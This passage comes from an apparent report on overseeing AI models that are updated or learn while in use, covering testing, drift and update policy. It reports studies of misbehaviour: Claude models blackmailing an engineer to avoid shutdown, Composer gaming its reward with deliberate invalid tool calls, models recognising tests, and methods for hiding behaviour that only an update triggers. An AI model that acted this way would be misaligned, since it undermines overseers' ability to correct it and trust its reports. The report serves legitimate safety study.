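- **Testing by hand.** Some experts said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.
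- **Safety tests.** The ones that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.
- **A trial with a small number of users.** They seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI relied on the good metrics despite the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the flattering model for up to five days. They would have had it much longer if OpenAI had needed to train a replacement.

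The user trial was bound to have trouble detecting flattery, because it measured approval and people often enjoy being flattered. A better trial would also have people outside the conversation judge the answers, particularly when a user describes a risky plan. Rerunning old tests would not have helped either. OpenAI writes that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Its tests had not kept up with changes in how people used the model, a problem that can also affect a frozen model. The company has since promised to add tests for flattery and to treat concerns about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements look good.

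### Narrow training with broad effects

An update can also make a model behave worse in areas unrelated to the update. Betley and colleagues, who ran the *Terminator* experiment described earlier, showed that fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This matters to a business that fine-tunes a model on its own records, which may contain careless or dishonest work.

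The effect is broad but uneven, so a tester who asks a few unrelated questions could easily miss it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated where the effect appears by comparing a model's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. They found that the training shifted this activity in similar directions on the training questions and on the wider test questions. The model's activity on a test question before fine-tuning also helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards. A developer might use this to choose test questions, but a deployer without access to the weights cannot. The researchers also tried different training schedules, but found none that taught the narrow material equally well while leaving the model clearly better aligned elsewhere.

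Repairs may conceal the problem. Common interventions "can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers", according to the subtitle of *Conditional misalignment* (2026). A repaired model might then pass general tests and misbehave only when a request contains the right cue. The tester should include requests that share the subject, wording or format of the original training data, since these are plausible cues. The tester should also run the comparison with step-by-step reasoning on and off, because Kaplan's fine-tuned model behaved so differently in the two settings.

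### Two models that pass the same tests

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that no test of a model's answers before fine-tuning can establish whether its good behaviour will continue afterwards.

The proof starts with a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of a request x and an unacceptable answer y. A model f is aligned before the update if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. One step of training on a set of examples V then changes the weights θ to

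θ₊ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

Here L measures how badly the model does on V, ∇L is the direction of weight change that increases L fastest, and α is the step size. The model is robustly aligned if it still avoids every forbidden answer after this one step, for any α. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so a model that fails this test is unlikely to stay aligned through a full update. But the condition is strict, because it includes steps larger than any sensible developer would take.

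Two models can give identical answers and react differently to training because the same calculation can be stored in different weights. Take a toy model that multiplies its input by a first weight and then by a second. One copy has the weights 1 and 1, and another has 10 and 0.1. Both multiply any input by 1, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Now train each copy for one step on the same example, which asks for an output of 1.1 when the input is 1. (The loss is half the squared error and α is 0.1.)

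| Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.00 |

The first copy moves slightly towards 1.1. The second shoots past it, because its large first weight magnifies any change in the other one.

The proof does the same with a layer of a neural network, written as two matrices W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ and W₁ with AW₁ leaves the product, and so the model's answers, unchanged, but it changes the effect of a training step. With enough spare weights, someone can choose A so that a training step on harmless examples makes the model give a particular forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers someone can hide in a model this way grows in proportion to its number of spare weights.

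The experiments use two language models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights and Mistral with 7 billion. The researchers trained a "fragile" copy of each to answer well with its present weights but badly after one training step on 32 harmless instruction-following examples. For refusals, answering badly meant helping with harmful requests. For honesty, it meant giving deliberately false answers to trivia questions. For privacy, it meant revealing facts about invented authors that the model had supposedly forgotten.

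The table gives the results for Llama. The last two columns show what happened when the single step used other harmless data.

| Test | Ordinary model, before and after | Fragile model before | After the planned examples | After other instructions (Dolly) | After maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 98%, 97% | 95% | 9% | 22% | 92% |
| Correct trivia answers | 59%, 58% | 55% | 6% | 53% | 55% |
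| "Forgotten" facts revealed | 0%, 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The hidden behaviour usually appeared when the new data resembled the planned examples, but the maths problems barely triggered it. It also depended on the size of the step. When the researchers planned for a step ten times smaller, the fragile models either failed the tests before the step or did not turn harmful after it.

The researchers added adapters of different sizes to Llama. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that are trained while the rest stay fixed. They then counted how many random sequences the model could hide until the update. The number rose roughly in proportion to the size of the adapter, as the proof predicts. The underlying model had 3 billion weights throughout, so this is only indirect evidence that large models can hide more than small ones.

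Ordinary models do not seem to be nearly this fragile. The unaltered models scored much the same before and after a single step. In the worst result of the main comparison, Mistral's share of safe answers on AdvBench fell from 85% to 79%. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* leaves open whether such extreme fragility ever arises without somebody building it in. Milder forms do occur, and the paper cites work in which training a model too hard on as few as ten harmless examples broke its refusals.

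The extreme case is therefore mainly a worry for a company that gets its model from a source it doesn't trust, or that fears sabotage during training. Such a company has a reason not to update the model, since behaviour that only an update can trigger stays dormant while the weights are frozen. If it does want to update, it can apply the planned update to a copy and test that, because the proof only covers tests done before the update. It has to repeat the tests after every later update, which is much harder for a system that learns while in use.

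### Whether an update makes the intended correction

A new version can pass all the old tests and still have the fault that led to the update. It may have learned to behave well only on cases like those it was trained on.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Anthropic. In fictional dilemmas, the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attributed this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted largely of ordinary conversations without tools. That training had been enough for a chatbot, but people had started to use Claude as an agent.

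Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
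| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect until they included reasons. Conversations in which the AI advises a user facing a dilemma matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the AI doesn't face the dilemma itself. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. The rate went back up to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

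The results on other tests matter more for judging an update. Training on dilemmas similar to those in a test lowered the score on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped blackmailing people after Anthropic trained it on such dilemmas, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. A developer who trains on a test can therefore lose a good way to detect a fault while much of the fault remains.

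In one experiment, broader training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and they do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

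Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, gave a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues picked out the methods that worked best on one well-studied failure, while Lindsey describes how such training tends to turn out. An ordinary update may therefore not generalise as well as the best one in a published experiment.

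*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some hopeful evidence from a wider range of faults. AI agents designed corrective training for ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten failures already had public tests, on which the agents could try one method after another. A fault that has just appeared, such as a stale norm or a new kind of user harm, has no such test until somebody writes one.

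New versions may also be harder to check. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If testers relied on reading the old version's reasoning, they may find no problems in the new one only because less of its thinking is visible. They should then give more weight to what each version does when comparing the two.

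A deployer can check whether an update corrected a model too narrowly by testing the same rule in different kinds of task. Suppose the update was meant to teach the model the German rule that lets tenants object by email. The deployer can ask about the rule, ask the model to draft an objection, and have it sort a landlord's mail as an agent. If the model answers the question correctly but files a tenant's emailed objection as invalid, it has learned the rule but fails to apply it when sorting mail.

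## Overseeing a model that learns while in use

When a system learns from its users, people are soon using a version that no tester has examined. How hard this makes oversight depends largely on where the system stores what it learns.

### Where a system keeps what it learns

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort learning during use by what changes.

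| What changes | How long the change lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the current conversation | Until the conversation ends | Start a new conversation |
| A stored memory, such as notes or files | Until someone edits or deletes it | Delete it or restore an earlier copy |
| The model's weights | Until the next change to the weights | Restore a saved copy of the old weights |

All chatbots learn within a conversation, but what they learn is lost when it ends, so this report does not count it as continual learning. This learning can still weaken a model's safeguards during the conversation.

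Many commercial systems now have a stored memory. *Learning on the Job*, a July 2026 paper, shows how an agent with frozen weights can use one. While the agent works on a task, it gets no hint of the right answer. Afterwards it may receive only a sign of success, such as a customer confirming that a problem is solved. If it failed, it may receive the correct sequence of actions. It can then use these lessons in later tasks.

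Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial version, which opened for public testing in April 2026. Several agents can share one memory. The retailer Rakuten says the memory cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%. In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a trial feature called dreaming, which reviews past sessions on a schedule and reorganises the memory, combining lessons from different agents. Developers can approve each change or let dreaming apply them automatically.

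Learning through weight updates is rarer. The best-documented commercial case is Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then runs automated tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant regression. In a trial with live users, the share of Composer's edits that people kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

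Composer learns from experience during use, but Cursor tests each version before release, so the updates are still discrete. A general-purpose model that continuously changes its own weights remains a research goal. In October 2026, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed discussed their new company, Oak Lab, on Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The company aims to build agents that learn continuously in this way.

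### How test results expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses its imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show what could go wrong. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. It then updates its weights from users' reactions for six months.

Some of those users are security researchers who discuss flaws for good reasons, and CodeBot gets better at exploiting those flaws. Others object when it refuses a request, saying they are security professionals. Most are telling the truth, and CodeBot learns that giving in usually makes people happy. Criminals are also happy when they get what they want, so rewarding CodeBot for user satisfaction gives it no reason to distinguish them from honest users. CodeBot might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. By then, the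 release report no longer describes the model people are using.

The training method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) has a similar weakness. It uses a person's next message as a clue to how the model should have answered the previous one. This made models better at following instructions, but the method cannot by itself distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards harm.

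Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties while in commercial use. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, such as garbled commands, so Composer learned to make such calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the second problem through its monitoring and changed the reward.

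Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users have work to finish. This is true of faults that users notice and dislike. Real use offers much less protection against flattery, and a flattering model passed OpenAI's user trial in 2025.

Frequent updates can also hide a slow decline. Suppose a company released a new version every five hours, and each version raised the failure rate by 0.01 percentage points. No practical test would detect the difference between one version and the next, but after 500 versions, or about 15 weeks, the rate would be 5 points higher. The company should therefore compare each version with both the previous version and a fixed earlier one.

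Version names become less useful when a model keeps changing. "GPT-4-0613" referred to one set of weights, but there is no obvious point at which a continually learning model becomes a new version. If every customer's copy learns separately, there may be thousands of versions at once. After an incident, investigators would have to work out whether the fault came from the original training, later learning or both. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a small model on a phone learns from data that never leaves the device. That protects privacy but could leave investigators without the data that explains a change. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports experiments in which an agent asked to fix an application retrained the model that powered both the agent and the application. Such retraining could remove a refusal from every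 service using that model.

Constant retesting only partly solves the problem. Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026) that current tests cost too much to run continually, and that a model that learns from everything may learn the tests. Filters and monitors can also become outdated because developers tune them to the released model. They may then miss new kinds of failure or raise alarms about requests the model has since learned to handle.

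### Safety lost without an attacker

Experiments show that ordinary learning can weaken safeguards. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through three rounds of software problems and write down the strategies that had helped. They then put those notes in its prompt and asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights never changed, so a test of the model without its notes would have missed the problem. Some of the drop may have come from filling the prompt with programming text rather than from anything the agent had learned.

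Changes to weights had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues had two small models invent coding tasks and learn by solving them for 200 training steps. They tested the models every ten steps and found that safety gradually declined. At least one of these models had only been pre-trained, so it had little safety training to lose. But a larger, instruction-trained model also became less safe after training on tasks it had invented.

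An agent can also learn from its memory to pursue good ratings at the user's expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's records linked some habit to past success. In one case, the records led an agent to reassure a patient who had been shot and suggest deep breathing. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the harmful habit in more than 60% of cases. The researchers designed the records to elicit this behavior, so the figure doesn't measure how often real records would mislead the models.

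Damage from memory seems easy to undo. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents whose memory has gone wrong, agents gave unsafe answers much less often when the researchers removed the memory.

### How its values could change

A system that refuses less often may still have the same broad aims. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways the aims themselves could change.

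During ordinary training, a developer can remove tasks that teach bad habits and add examples of good behaviour. A model that learns while in use trains on whatever work its customers bring. One experiment cited in the essay trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. This training rewards the agent for helping the student deceive a teacher. The essay suggests giving a learning model a little training in good character every day before it returns to work.

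An agent that reflects on its values may come to see them as special cases of something simpler and broader. People do this when they start with ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who judge actions only by their effect on total welfare. The result can be admirable, such as greater concern for animals, or monstrous, such as a plan to end suffering by killing everyone.

Such reflection might start when an agent's goals conflict, when it meets a situation for which nobody has clear preferences, or when it adopts a new view of something like consciousness. Developers may also encourage it. Anthropic says in its constitution that it hopes Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them. Until recently, a model's conclusions disappeared when the conversation ended, but memory can preserve them. The essay acknowledges that several other researchers disagree about whether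 reflection would change an agent's values in this way.

A chatbot's personality currently spreads mainly through people. Some users have posted prompts online that recreate a particular personality in other people's chats. If many copies of a model shared a memory, one copy could influence the others directly. Values that favour gaining long-term influence would be especially likely to spread, because a copy that held them would have a reason to pass them on.

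All three dangers are greater when a system can move arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined, and when people cannot read what it has learned. A limited memory in plain text avoids both problems and gives monitors something extra to inspect. But text files are easy to copy, which could help a bad personality spread. According to the essay, it is plausible that companies will keep unlimited, unreadable learning mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots to the public, unless competitors or regulators push them to do otherwise, but how likely this is remains uncertain.

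Learning during use could also undo a protection described earlier, the removal of dangerous material from training data. An attacker could teach the model the missing knowledge one piece at a time. A filter that would block the whole collection might let each piece through.

### Whether drift tends towards misalignment

Values could change in any of these ways without becoming worse on balance. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) examines a reason to expect them to become worse. According to its Alignment Drift Hypothesis, an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for good results on a fixed set of imperfect tests.

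One argument for overseeing a model that learns while in use is based on entropy, the tendency of physical systems to become more disordered. A warm pot in a cold room cools because heat can spread out in far more ways than it can stay in the pot. An aligned system is also in an unusual state, so random changes to its weights or memory would probably make it less aligned. Developers can counteract this by testing and correcting the system, but fixed tests may become less useful as changes they cannot detect build up.

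The earlier objection applies here because only hidden misalignment would outlast developers' corrections, and that is an unusual state too. The hypothesis therefore needs a second argument, the counting argument. According to this argument, many different goals could lead a system to behave well under observation while planning something else, and far fewer would make it truly aligned. Clymer and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested this claim.

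In a simulation of how fast drift might be, 10,000 agents all started out aligned. Each had its own chance of becoming misaligned at each step and its own chance of being caught if it did. The agents that drifted fastest tended to be caught and removed, so those that remained were increasingly slow to drift. The average time before an agent drifted grew in proportion to the number of steps.

Some simple mathematics shows what follows. If the average time at step t is c × t, about 1/(c × t) of the agents drift at that step. Adding these fractions up to step T gives roughly

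(1/c) × ln T,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 10 steps to 100 therefore costs about as much alignment as going from 100 to 1,000. If c were 20, each tenfold increase would cost at most about 12 percentage points.

This result depends on the simulation's starting agents. When few of them drifted slowly, much more misalignment built up before the decline levelled off. The simulation therefore cannot show whether drift would take weeks or centuries in practice.

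A second simulation trains a model with only four adjustable numbers against a detector of misalignment. Each time the detector raises an alarm, training makes the model more aligned but also makes the detector slightly less reliable, and alignment eventually collapses unless fooling the detector carries a large enough penalty. A real model might incur such a penalty if the detector relied on knowledge that the model also needed for its work.

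The evidence from real models is mixed. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned two models without selecting for alignment, then tested them on dilemmas that pitted obeying the law against preserving themselves. In one dilemma, the model could give lawmakers honest advice about an off-switch for AI or mislead them to protect its own freedom. LLaMA-70B hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis does not predict. The researchers could not explain the difference between the models.

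They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false of current AI agents but might hold for more capable ones. The declines that Shao and colleagues measured are consistent with this conclusion, because the hypothesis concerns faults that ordinary safety tests miss. Those declines showed up in such tests, so developers could find and correct the faults.

### Testing where a system is heading

Testing a general-purpose system after every change is impractical, especially if it learns separately for each user. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how it changes over time:

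1. Put copies of the system through long series of simulated conversations and tasks. Include ordinary users, attackers and, for agents, tasks that they choose themselves.
2. Pause the learning at regular intervals, and test what each copy can do and how it tends to behave.
3. Use the results to estimate how often ordinary use leads to a dangerous state, and how easily an attacker could bring one about.
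4. Train a monitor on these records to predict how a system in real use will change, and to give a warning when it becomes unsure.

Before release, CodeBot's tester could send six months of requests from impatient but honest developers to one copy, and the same requests plus some from a few criminals to another. If both copies began helping with malware by the third month, the company would know that ordinary feedback was enough to cause the problem.

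The forecasts could be unreliable for two reasons. First, tiny differences may grow, as they do in the weather. If a difference of 0.1% between two copies doubled after every session, it would exceed 100% after ten sessions. Second, the system might settle into one of several lasting patterns of behaviour, and the simulations might never reach the dangerous one. Simulations can therefore show that a dangerous pattern exists, but they can't rule one out, however many are run.

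Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to choose ways of learning that avoid these problems. A learning rule could shrink small differences instead of magnifying them. A system could also stop learning before it changed more than anyone could reliably predict.

Nobody appears to have tried the whole approach on a commercial system. Shao and colleagues did a small part of it when they tested models every ten steps. Another team has forecast how a language model's behaviour changes within a conversation, which is much easier than forecasting changes over months of use.

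Some tests stay useful even when the right answers change. Chan gives the example of a self-driving car, which should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night. If the laws change, the car's behaviour should change too, but it should still be the same by day and by night. Similarly, a tester could check whether CodeBot handles a request the same way whatever job the user claims to have. Researchers have not yet applied such tests to continual learning. A model could also pass them by being consistently wrong.

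### Limits on learning

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed several limits on systems that learn during use and warned that none was fully developed. Developers and researchers have tried parts of these proposals.

**Bounds on drift.** A developer could forbid a model to move too far from the version that testers examined. Distance between weights is a poor measure by itself, because a small step can transform the behaviour of a fragile model. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead look for a region T of possible weights in which the model provably keeps a chosen property. For every set of weights θ′ in T,

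average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ,

where φ measures failure on a request x with the right answer y, and δ is the highest acceptable average. If training proposes weights outside T, the method moves them back inside. The guarantee then holds whatever data the model learned from. In practice, the researchers estimate the average from a limited sample, which leaves a small chance of error.

The method worked on standard image tests, hate-speech classification and adaptation to other languages, but these are much smaller problems than overseeing a leading chatbot. Each new task can also shrink the region that is safe for all tasks, leaving less room to learn. The guarantee protects against regressions, but it covers only the old requests and the old right answers, so a model that never changes would satisfy it even while going out of date.

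**Update logs** are already in commercial use for stored memory. Anthropic records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version. A log of weight changes is less informative because it can list the training data but cannot show in readable form what the model learned from each example.

**Stable and changeable parts.** *LiSA* (2026) keeps a basic safety filter fixed and puts new rules in a separate memory. Users report the system's mistakes. Some reports will be wrong, so the system applies a broad new rule only when enough reports support it. A company using Anthropic's memory service can separate the two parts more simply, by making its shared memory read-only and letting agents write only to a separate memory for each user.

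Skills and safety training are much harder to separate within a model's weights, because the same weights hold both. How developers write the safety training may affect how well it lasts. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) finds that stock refusals produce a much stronger training signal than answers written for each request, and that the choice between them affects how the model behaves under later updates.

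**Triggers for retesting.** The simplest approach is to test every new version before release, as Cursor does. Triggers based on how far a system has drifted are still mostly proposals, but a deployer with a memory-based agent can set its own, such as retesting after every thousand new memories or whenever the refusal rate changes noticeably. Another proposal is to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, but researchers do not yet have mature tools to track them as a model learns.

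### Compared with a frozen model

A frozen model's test results expire too. Its users change, and so do the right answers. The formula for average misalignment from the first section makes the comparison exact. Let m₀ be the model at release and m₁ the model after it has learned. The change in a learning model's average loss is then

(the change if the model had stayed frozen) + Σ D₁(x) × (loss₁(m₁, x) − loss₁(m₀, x)).

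The last term is zero for a frozen model. For a learning model, it is negative if learning has helped and positive if learning has done harm. In the worked illustration, the frozen model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 4.2%, and about 2 percentage points of that rise came from a change in official advice. A model that learned the new advice could give new harmful answers to almost 2% of requests without exceeding the frozen model's rate. But the new failures might be more serious, and the deployer would have less experience with them.

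To measure that last term, a deployer has to keep a copy of the original system, give both versions the same recent requests, and grade their answers by current standards. If the learning system does worse, the deployer can switch back to the copy. If both do badly, the original was already out of date, and undoing the learning will not help.

The frozen model has a clearer advantage after an incident, because an investigator can run the same snapshot with the same instructions and documents hundreds of times and see how often the fault returns. With a learning system, the investigator also needs its memory or weights as they were when the incident happened. Cursor could in principle save every version of Composer, because its users share them. Saving a full set of weights for each of a million users would be far more expensive. If the operator keeps dated copies of the memory, a frozen model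 with a stored memory is easier to investigate, because the investigator can run the model with and without the memory to see whether the memory caused the fault.

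## Choosing to keep, patch, replace or retire a model

When tests show that a deployed system has aged, the operator can often fix the fault by adding a line to the instructions or supplying a better set of documents, and can undo either change in minutes. New weights need much more testing because they can change any part of the model's behaviour. It is sensible to start with the smallest change that might work, and to change nothing while failure rates stay within limits the operator set before release.

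### Seven remedies

The table starts with the least invasive remedy and ends with the most invasive.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves untouched | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| State today's date | Confident answers about facts that may have changed | The old facts themselves, and outdated values | Behaviour with dates from during and after the training period |
| Add retrieval | Old facts, and old estimates of public opinion | Poor judgement, wrong goals, jailbreaks | Questions about the past as well as the present; outdated or hostile documents |
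| Revise the written instructions | Norms and user needs that someone can put into words | Wrong goals, and cases that nobody foresaw | Every main use, because the instructions are part of every conversation |
| Update a separate filter | Newly known attacks and new abusive language | Weaknesses in the weights, and copies that other people run | Old attacks, and harmless requests that resemble the new ones |
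| Train the model further | Faults that persist despite clear instructions | Possibly the same fault in unfamiliar settings | Everything, including unrelated behaviour |
| Replace the model | Any kind of ageing, if the new model is better | The gap between the new model's knowledge cutoff and its release; faults in the operator's own documents | Everything, plus the instructions and filters written for the old model |
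| Withdraw it | All harm from the operator's own service | Copies that other people hold, and the needs that the service met | What users turn to instead |

A German advice service's chatbot might still tell tenants to object to a notice by signed letter after the law has changed to allow email. Today's date gives the model a reason to check the law, but it still has to retrieve the new rule, ideally from a database of dated statutes like the one Prior and colleagues built. If the chatbot reads the new law and still tells tenants to send a letter, the operator can add a sentence about email to its instructions. That works for one rule or for twenty. If the chatbot ignores new statutes in general, further training or a different model is a better remedy than hundreds of extra sentences.

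Filters need the most frequent changes, because NIST advises updating guardrails against each new attack. Filters are also the easiest trained part to replace. Sangfor needed less than a day for each new version of its filter.

A wrong goal is a reason to depart from the order in the table. Suppose the advice service also runs an agent that sorts letters, and the agent starts deleting tenants' objections because an empty inbox always earned approval in training. Documents and instructions will not remove that goal, and further training might only hide it. The operator should remove the agent's ability to delete letters the same day and look for a repair afterwards. This partial withdrawal does not affect the chatbot's other work.

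Patches also accumulate. An instruction written for last year's users may conflict with one written for this year's, and the operator may have forgotten why either is there. The operator can rerun the tests with each patch removed in turn and delete the patches that no longer help. If the remaining patches interfere with one another, or a newer model passes the same tests without them, it is probably time to replace the model.

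Some changes to the instructions also change the standard the model has to meet, and a product team should not be able to loosen its own model's test. When a legislature changes the law, the team only has to copy the new rule. When manners or contested moral views change, someone outside the team should approve the new standard and record the reason, preferably after hearing from people the answers affect. The tester can then grade the same answers by both the old and new standards. If the failure rate falls only under the new standard, the model hasn't improved.

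### How often to update

Infrequent updates let harm from staleness build up, but each update requires paying for tests and risks regressions. A simple formula illustrates this trade-off with invented numbers.

Measure all harm in one unit, such as thousands of euros. Suppose staleness does no harm just after an update, and that the monthly harm then grows by s every month, so that it reaches s × t after t months. Over an interval of T months the total is sT²/2, which averages sT/2 per month. Each update costs

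K = C + pR,

where C is the cost of testing, p is the chance of a serious regression and R is the damage it would do. Spread over the interval, that is K/T per month, so the average monthly cost is

sT/2 + K/T.

The first part grows with T and the second shrinks. The slope of the sum is s/2 − K/T², which is zero when

T = √(2K/s).

If s = 0.5, C = 4, p = 0.05 and R = 100, then K is 4 + 5 = 9 and T is √36, or 6 months. The table shows how T changes when one of these inputs changes.

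| Case | K | Best interval | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 9 | 6.0 months | 3.0 |
| Chance of a regression doubles to 10% | 14 | 7.5 months | 3.7 |
| Harm from staleness grows twice as fast | 9 | 4.2 months | 4.2 |
| Testing costs rise from 4 to 20 | 25 | 10.0 months | 5.0 |

Doubling p lengthens the interval by only a quarter, partly because testing costs stay the same and partly because the formula for the interval takes a square root. The exact timing matters even less. With the original numbers, updating every four or nine months costs 3.25 per month, about 8% more than the minimum.

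The hardest number to estimate is p. An operator who has seen one serious regression in 20 updates might put it at 5%, but with so few updates the true chance could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. The best interval between updates would then be anywhere from four to eleven months. The formula also fails when R includes a disaster that no later saving could make up for. In that case the operator should set a limit on p and not update until tests show that p is within it.

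The calculation leaves out how old a new model's knowledge already is. If that knowledge is eight months old at release, staleness adds 8s, or 4 units a month, however often the operator updates, which is more than the entire minimum cost of 3. The operator may then gain more from retrieval, which can shorten the lag, than from buying new versions more often.

Different parts of a system should be updated at different intervals. If updating a filter costs only 0.1 units, and harm from new attacks grows at the same rate of 0.5, the best interval is about 19 days. A company can reasonably retrain its filter every few weeks and change its main model twice a year.

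The formula assumes that harm builds up evenly, but a court ruling or a newly published jailbreak can raise the monthly harm by J overnight. If the next planned update is τ months away, waiting for it adds J × τ of harm, so an immediate extra update is worthwhile when J × τ is greater than K. With K at 9 and J at 3, that means whenever the planned update is more than three months away. With J at 30, the threshold falls to nine days. An inexpensive patch will often remove most of the harm in the meantime.

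A fixed calendar also produces updates after quiet periods, when they offer little benefit but are just as likely to cause a regression. An operator can address both problems by using triggers, such as retesting when a law in its field changes, complaints rise in one group of users, or a public jailbreak works on its system. But triggers only cover changes that somebody is watching for, so the operator should also set a deadline for a full review.

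### Approving changes to medical software in advance

If every change to an approved product needs a new approval, C is high and makers have a reason to leave old versions in place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, their possible effects, and how the maker will develop, test and introduce them. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

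In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe how they used such a plan to update Fibresolve. This software reads chest scans and helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when any of these is missing.

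The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Under the plan, the new version had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse at detecting the disease or at ruling it out, even allowing for sampling error.

| Result | First version | Second version | Difference, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 83 patients with the disease that it detected | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
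| Share of the 217 other patients that it correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version passed easily, but the evidence that it is better is weak. The two versions disagreed on about ten patients, and the published percentages imply that the new version was right about eight of them and the old one about two. The formula for paired comparisons in the section on new versions gives a z of about 1.9, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

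The plan also required the new version to meet the same minimum scores as the original device. Without fixed minimums, each update could be slightly worse than the last and still pass. But the minimum for detection was only 30%, which would not have prevented a considerable decline.

This test checked for regressions but could not detect ageing, because the patients came from records collected between 2005 and 2018. Both versions could score well on those patients and still do badly on patients in 2026 if scanners, treatments or the people who get referred have changed. A plan could deal with this by requiring some recent cases in every comparison.

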